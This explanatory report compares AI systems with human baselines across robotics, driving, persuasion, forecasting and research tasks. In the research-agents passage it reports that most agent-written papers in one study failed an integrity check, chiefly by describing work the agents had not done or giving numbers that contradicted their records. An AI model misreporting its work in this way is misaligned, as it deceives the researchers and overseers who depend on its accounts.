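The second and third rows give the fairest comparison between the two years. On the same 50 tasks, the success rate more than tripled even though the robots had less time. The runner-up did slightly better on the new tasks (43.8%), so adding them may explain a small part of the overall rise.

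Scores on the public layouts can overstate a system's ability. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a system called A²-MEAS completed 45.4% of its public trials. In the official private test, the entry listed under that method completed 32.0%. The developers may have tuned the system to the public layouts, or the two tests may have used different versions.

Choosing the best of many attempts raises scores even more. He et al. calculate that their success rate would be 79.5% if a trial counted as solved whenever any version of their system had solved it. This measure is similar to pass@k, and it shows how much of the remaining problem is reliability.

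General-purpose AI models can also control the robot. Larchenko and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 14 tasks, and it averaged a Q-score of 63.9%, compared with 10.8% for their trained robot software. The model uses camera images to write short programs that set goals, such as where to move a gripper, and a separate controller carries out the movement. The researchers chose these tasks partly because GPT-6 Astra had done better on them in earlier trials, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random selection. They also cite another team's test, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 37% of all 100 tasks, with one trial each.

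The simulation pauses while the model computes its next action, but a pan on a real stove would keep heating. In Larchenko and colleagues' tests, a typical trial took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars.

### Demonstrations and unfamiliar homes

A company's video of a robot folding a shirt shows that the robot succeeded at least once. The company may have sped up the video, left out failures or trained the robot in the same room. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed demonstrations and commercial use as of February 2026 and found little evidence that most household skills carried over to new homes. In one video, a robot watering plants did not appear to be working on its own.

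Some of the best evidence came from laundry folding. Physical Intelligence reported that its robot succeeded 95% of the time on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. The robot also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Robots from another company, DYNA, folded more than 200,000 towels for businesses in three months, and 99% of the work met the quality standard. The towel result is strong evidence of reliability, but only on simple, uniform items.

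Physical Intelligence trained a robot to tidy bedrooms using data from about 104 homes. In homes it had not seen, the robot did almost as well as a robot trained in those homes, but it often failed on its first try. Cooking was much further behind, and no general-purpose robot had made a pasta dish or a salad. Robots were typically two to ten times slower than people at household tasks, though their speed matters less if the owner is out.

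Other tests measure how much performance drops when the setting changes.

| System and task | Familiar setting | Changed setting | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhinoVLA, towel folding | 67% | 43% | Robot, workspace or object positions |
| π0.5, three-step task | 87% | 52% | Robot, workspace or object positions |
| Gemma, household assistance in simulation | 60.3% | 42.0% | Home |

The first two rows are results from real robots, reported in *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026). The third comes from *HomeLoop* (2026), which tested a language model in ten additional simulated homes. A scripted program had completed all of these tasks in the same homes, so they were possible. People would probably do a little worse in a stranger's kitchen too, if only because they would have to look for things, but these tests didn't measure how much worse.

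### Hands or control software?

A robot may drop a cup because its gripper is too clumsy or because its software moved the gripper to the wrong place. Comparing the robot with a person using their own hands can't separate these causes. If a person operates the same robot remotely and succeeds, the robot's body is good enough for the task, so the software's failures must come from how it interprets sensor data or controls the robot.

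*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with expert human operators who controlled the same robot arms under the same task rules. The 18 tasks, performed on three types of two-armed robots, included hanging mugs, plugging in a charger and putting the cap on a pen. Each program had ten trials per task, or 180 in total. The researchers also ran a separate set of 42 tasks in simulation.

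| Measure | Real robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert operators' success rate | 100% | 76.0% |
| Best program's success rate | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| Human lead with the same robot | 87.2 points | 67.2 points |
| Experts' failure rate | 0% | 24.0% |

The real robots' hardware was capable of every task, so the whole 87-point gap comes from control. In simulation, experts failed about a quarter of the time, which could be due to the simulated robot, the remote controls or the operators.

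The experts' score is a minimum for what the hardware can do, because better software could outperform a person struggling with the controls. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes remote operation as slow and error-prone for delicate tasks such as threading a nut, even for experienced operators.

The baseline also favors people in some ways. The operators of the real robots each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the demonstrations used to train the software. The researchers needed successful demonstrations of every task, so they had little reason to include tasks that operators couldn't do. If the operators could see the robot directly, they also had a better view than its cameras gave the software. The results are from early July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

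The human lead varied greatly from task to task. The best program stacked bowls in 70% of trials on one robot, but none of the ten programs ever plugged in the charger. In *Teleopit* (2026), remote operators succeeded in 96 of 100 trials on an easier task, putting a bottle in a box. Two programs trained on the operators' demonstrations succeeded in 18 and 19 of 20 trials. With so few trials, those scores are too close to show a human lead.

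People also recorded all the BEHAVIOR demonstrations by operating the simulated robot, so the robot's body can do those chores. However, finished demonstrations don't show how often operators fail, so they aren't a human baseline.

### Moravec's paradox

In the same month that none of these programs could plug in a charger, other AI systems earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*: tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa.

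Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built that experience into large parts of the human brain. We see a cup and pick it up without noticing how much work the brain does. Abstract thought is much newer, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so we are not yet very good at it. It feels difficult to us but may not be difficult for a machine.

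The paradox is a useful warning against judging a task's difficulty by how hard it feels. But the inverse relationship it describes between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines may owe much to the choice of examples. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 easy for both people and machines, 25 hard for both, 25 easy only for people and 25 easy only for machines. Across all 100, how hard a task is for people would be unrelated to how hard it is for machines. But if we discussed only the 50 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, we would see a perfect inverse relationship.

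To test the paradox as a law, we would need a representative sample of tasks, which neither Moravec's examples nor the contrast between a charger and an olympiad provides. We also can't use the evolutionary explanation to predict how long the human lead will last. Stanford HAI considers the shortage of training data the biggest constraint on robots, and developers can reduce that shortage by recording more demonstrations.

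### Driverless cars

Driving relies heavily on perception and movement, yet machines already do it well enough for commercial use. By late 2025, Waymo was providing about 450,000 driverless trips a week in US cities. Rivière and Denain point out that navigation tolerates larger errors than handling objects does. A robot can cross a room ten centimeters off course, but it can't grasp a glass if its hand is off by that much.

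Driving is also easier to compare fairly, because people and software control similar vehicles, although driverless cars have extra sensors. US reports of crashes involving automated vehicles rose from roughly 10–25 a month in the early 2020s to often more than 80 a month by late 2024 and 2025, but the number of these vehicles on the road also grew, so crash counts alone are a poor measure of how safely they drive.

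Waymo instead compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives the figures through September 2025, as reproduced by Stanford HAI.

| Crashes with a reported injury | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 8 | 198 |
| Front-to-rear, between vehicles | 44 | 76 |
| Involving pedestrians | 4 | 51 |
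| All types, added together | 94 | 501 |

Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, a gap far too large to be due to chance. It also had fewer crashes serious enough to set off an airbag. The smaller difference in front-to-rear crashes is hard to interpret because the counts don't show which driver was at fault.

Matching distance and location matters because a busy city street has different risks from a quiet suburban road. The benchmark is an average of all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, so a careful, sober driver would do better. But even half the average number of injury crashes would be about 250, well above Waymo's 94.

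The comparison comes from Waymo itself and covers only the places where it operates. Stanford HAI notes that driverless services have mostly launched in areas with good weather, so the results may not apply to snow or ice. Remote staff can also take over when necessary, so the crash rate describes the software together with its human backup.

Deaths are too rare to allow a quick comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average about 2.5 deaths over 200 million miles. An equally safe driverless fleet would still have about an 8% chance of driving that far without a death.

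## Which tasks fell first, and how well this was predicted

In 2023, AI researchers expected machines to fold laundry within ten years and to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in about 27 years. But a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, while robots still fold only some kinds of clothes reliably. Forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. None of the common explanations for the order in which tasks fell fits every case.

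### Two lists of what people did better

*If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is It that People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, draws on a discussion among AI company staff, an economist and others to list work that AI seemed likely to struggle with. It opens with a quip that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. By July 2026, observers were naming different tasks. In the table, "untested" means that no published comparison with people appears to exist.

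| List | Task on which people led | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Building a business that turns $100,000 into $1 million in profit | Untested |
| Early 2025 | Planning a child's summer around camps, friends and family | Untested |
| Early 2025 | Writing an insightful blog post | Untested, but Epoch AI's staff accepted none of the models' short research reports unchanged |
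| Early 2025 | Software support, learning on the job | Untested |
| July 2026 | Playing a randomly chosen video game | AI ahead on ARC-AGI-3, top players ahead at Slay the Spire |
| July 2026 | Physical tasks | People ahead at most, but not at driving |
| July 2026 | Managing a team for a week or more | Untested |
| July 2026 | Forecasting as well as superforecasters | No clear difference on ForecastBench |
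| July 2026 | Expert software engineering | AI ahead in contests, no good baseline for maintained software |
| July 2026 | Mathematics at the level of the best mathematicians | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI |
| July 2026 | Guessing where a photograph was taken, against the best players | No newer comparison |

The 2025 list still stands largely because nobody has tested its items. GDPval covers some similar office work, but it gives the model all the necessary context, and the essay's contributors thought much of the difficulty was in gathering and remembering that context.

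Lists of benchmarks have gone out of date much faster. *9 Areas Where Humans Still Outperform AI*, a newsletter from late 2024, predicted that people would stay ahead on ARC-AGI for another two or three years, but OpenAI's o3 beat the average online worker's score that December. The newsletter also predicted that people would stay ahead on SimpleBench for the foreseeable future, but they lost that lead in less than two years. Of the eight tests compared in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, people still led on only one, which has questions about text and images together, according to Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks*.

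### Four explanations of the order

AI might do best where a program can check the result, there are many examples to learn from, the task is short, or developers are competing on a published benchmark. The table roughly classifies six tasks, and some entries are debatable.

| Task | A program can check it | Many examples | Takes people less than a day | Popular benchmark | Human lead in December 2026 |
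|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School contest mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Persuasion by text | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unit distance problem | No | No | No | No | No |
| Plugging in a charger | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writing a good research paper | No | Yes | No | No | Probably |

Programming contests fit the explanation based on checkable results, because software marks every attempt. The explanation doesn't account for plugging in a charger, which none of the ten programs tested in July 2026 ever managed, even though a sensor can detect whether the charger is in. A checkable result isn't enough if each attempt is slow, and a robot has to make its attempts in real time or in a simulation that may not match the real world.

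Anthropic's hiring tests best support the training-data explanation because they hold almost everything else constant. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the familiar chip problem but failed the unusual puzzles, although a program could score both. ARC-AGI-3 is an exception, because models mastered its unfamiliar games within about nine months, though practice on similar games may have helped. Research is a different kind of exception, since models have read huge numbers of papers. But papers leave out most failed experiments and abandoned ideas, so they contain few examples of how researchers decide what to try next.

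The time a task takes a person predicts AI success fairly well within METR's tests, but much less well across different kinds of task. For example, models still struggled in early 2026 to read analog clocks, which takes a person seconds, but a model has solved the unit distance problem, which had been open for 80 years.

Developers' attention to benchmarks is harder to assess as a cause of progress. The University of Sydney (2026) compares optimizing models for leaderboards to cramming for an exam. ARC-AGI-2 fits this comparison, since Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's color code without being told it. But GPT-4's answers to psychology exams at the University of Reading earned higher grades than most students' work, even though those exams had no leaderboard. Attention can also follow progress instead of causing it, because a leaderboard on which every model scores zero attracts little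 interest.

These explanations overlap. If a program can check the answers to a task, developers can also easily generate practice problems and build a benchmark for it. A handful of cases can't show which of these advantages matters most.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The finding that AI was more persuasive than experts suggests that AI can surpass people even at tasks without checkable results, since no program can tell whether an argument has changed someone's mind.

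In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something nonpolitical. The effect of each kind of persuader is the difference between its group's results and the control group's.

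| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
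| AI systems | – | Instructions to rely on information | About 13 |

The human baseline was unusually strong. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and the top performers in most groups won up to £1,000. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the average for AI.

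The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After using it, they made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length made much more difference. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The limits changed speed, length and content together, so the experiment doesn't prove that the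 number of claims was the cause.

This finding weakens the explanation based on checkable results but doesn't refute it. AI won by quickly supplying a lot of relevant information, which models had learned to do for other purposes. Without that advantage, AI and people were equally persuasive. Researchers can also measure persuasion, though slowly, by asking people what they think before and after an attempt to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most transcripts partly because developers could use them, along with the measured effects, to train more persuasive models.

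In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence on average. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased them by 6.6 pence, about a third as much. That ratio is uncertain because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

The effect on opinions had mostly faded five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 to 1.9 points for AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 points for people. AI no longer had a detectable advantage in a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

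The experiments also covered only typed conversations between strangers. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply. A doctor writing to a patient, or a negotiator meeting someone in person, might still do better than AI. An earlier study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, used short debates. When GPT-4 had personal data about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairs that weren't tied.

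### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. For each task, about 250 of them estimated when a leading lab would first need less than a year to build a system for it. Their combined answers gave a date by which the task had a 50% chance of being feasible.

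| Task | Expected wait from 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 years | Done in three years (Riemann hypothesis) |
| Proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 22 years | Done in under three years (unit distance problem) |
| Researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 years | Not yet, according to early tests |
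| Installing the wiring in a new home | 17 years | Not yet |
| Folding laundry | Less than 10 years | Partly |

The researchers predicted that AI would succeed at mathematics far later than it did, and they wrongly expected it to do laundry first. Two results arrived more than 19 years before the dates by which the researchers gave them a 50% chance, which is hard to attribute to luck. One early result wouldn't show that a forecast was unreasonable, because a 50% date leaves room for earlier success.

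For years, researchers had been moving their estimates earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, found that they expected many milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had. Between 2022 and 2023, the average predicted date for 32 tasks moved one year earlier. Because a year had also passed, the expected wait fell by two years. Forecasters who can predict that they will soon make another revision in the same direction should make it now.

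The answers also depended heavily on wording. The 2023 survey asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 50% point was 17 years away when researchers were asked to name a year for a given probability, but 34 years away when they were asked to give a probability for a given year. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the combined date moved from 2047 to 2116. Because these differences are so large, a survey's exact dates deserve little weight.

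### Forecasts for particular tests

Forecasts for individual benchmarks are easier to score. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of the MATH benchmark, commissioned predictions from professional forecasters. They expected the best score on MATH to reach about 13% by mid-2022 and to pass 50% only in 2025, but Google's Minerva reached about 50% in June 2022. The forecasters were slightly too optimistic about how accurately image classifiers would label deliberately altered pictures. They expected about 70% accuracy, and the best system reached about 67%.

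A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to events that later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the IMO by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
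| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These four outcomes weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together, so the superforecasters' error was closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen.

General caution about technology doesn't explain that mistake, since the same people were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual members beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

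Some forecasts have been too early, or look likely to be. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that a model able to do everything a person can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields, would arrive in 2026 or 2027. With 2026 almost over, no model comes close to that in open-ended research or physical work. AI has usually passed tests sooner than forecasters expected, but predictions that it will soon do all human work have gone further than the evidence supports.

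### One scale for people and models

Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab have tried to place models on a single scale of human expertise. They used a method from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The lab added groups of people to the data as if they were models.

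| Group | Estimated ability | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet (GPT-5, the best model in the data, had 2.81) |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Projected for October 2027 |

The projection's 95% interval runs from May 2027 to March 2028, but it understates the uncertainty because most groups had only two to four scores. The level for top performers appears to be based on two scores. One is from the best player of a game about locating photographs, and the other is the olympiad medalist's score on 20 MATH problems, which has a standard error of about 7 points.

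A single scale also assumes that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for every person and model. Someone who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can nearly always answer a common-sense question, but a model that solves the chemistry problem may get the common-sense question wrong. The lab left out eight of 38 benchmarks for this reason. When it put them back, average people ranked above the domain experts, because average people had mostly taken tests that were easy for people and hard for AI.

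One reader objected that average people and experts are still employable, so models can't have passed them in any ordinary sense. The lab replied that the scale covers only accuracy on technical questions with definite answers. That answers the objection but makes the labels misleading, since "domain expert" normally describes what someone can do at work. Even for technical tasks, a single date for passing top performers makes little sense, because AI had beaten the best programmers in contests by July 2026.

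### A shrinking remainder or a widening split

On one view, the remaining human lead is temporary. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* observes that measurable tasks on which people easily beat machines used to be simple to list but are getting harder to find. Progress since then supports this, including on work without a simple answer key, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

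Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Much of their evidence comes from tests of whether AI can do research.

In one of these, Kapoor's group took the research questions of two papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference and gave them to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The original papers' authors then judged the system's work, because they were expected to know the subject better and take more care than ordinary reviewers. They gave the two AI papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). The system ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature competently, but it settled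 on hypotheses too early, rarely went back when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing unused. Some other researchers thought that better software around the model would fix some of these problems.

Larger tests give similar results. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on directions proposed by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Owen reports that agents in the InnovationEval test looked for a new way to train models and achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a method that people had invented. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents were good at finding errors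 when they ran the code but produced few new ideas.

These tests show that AI does poor open-ended research, but they are a weak comparison with humans. The InnovationEval agents competed with a method that had already succeeded, whereas many human projects fail. Another researcher given six days might also have disappointed the people who wrote the two conference papers, since they may prefer their own approach.

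Single tests also don't show that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing. Even a growing gap wouldn't show that the two kinds of work are on different paths. If scores on open-ended tasks followed the same S-shaped curve as scores on checkable ones, but two years later, the gap would still grow at first.

| Year | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
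| 0 | 12% | Under 1% | 12 |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| 3 | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 88% | 12 |

The gap seems to widen for two years, and then it closes. To tell a delay from a lasting gap, researchers need to repeat the same open-ended tests with new models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do regularly. If scores stay near zero while models keep improving at checkable work, their view will look much stronger. In one early comparison of this kind, models improved on METR's evaluation-design task within a year.

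### The AI effect

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting a skill as intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. People who use the term accuse critics of changing the standard after a machine meets it, as when chess was seen as a test of the mind until Deep Blue won, and as a matter of calculation afterward.

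Critics can reply that a test was always indirect evidence, and that how a machine passes it can show that it measured something else. This reply is more convincing when the critic stated the standard in advance. Chollet, for example, has helped replace his own tests twice but has kept the same definition of intelligence since 2019.

Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to one coherent set of technologies. If so, a list of AI's victories combines the achievements of many unrelated systems. In chess, for example, specialized programs have beaten the best players for decades, while general language models still played at about the level of a club player in mid-2026.

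The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of whether critics will stick to their standards. In early 2025, a mathematician commented on the essay about human strengths that anyone who proved such a conjecture would show judgment, creativity and the ability to manage complexity, though AI might find a more mechanical route. Anyone who accepts this now has to examine how AI contributed to the proof. Assuming without checking that the proof can't have needed creativity would be an example of the AI effect.

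Another commenter proposed that the distinctively human skill is deciding what is valuable, such as whether one logo suits a company better than another. A model can already choose a logo and give reasons, so the commenter must mean that this doesn't count as deciding, and no test score could settle whether it does.
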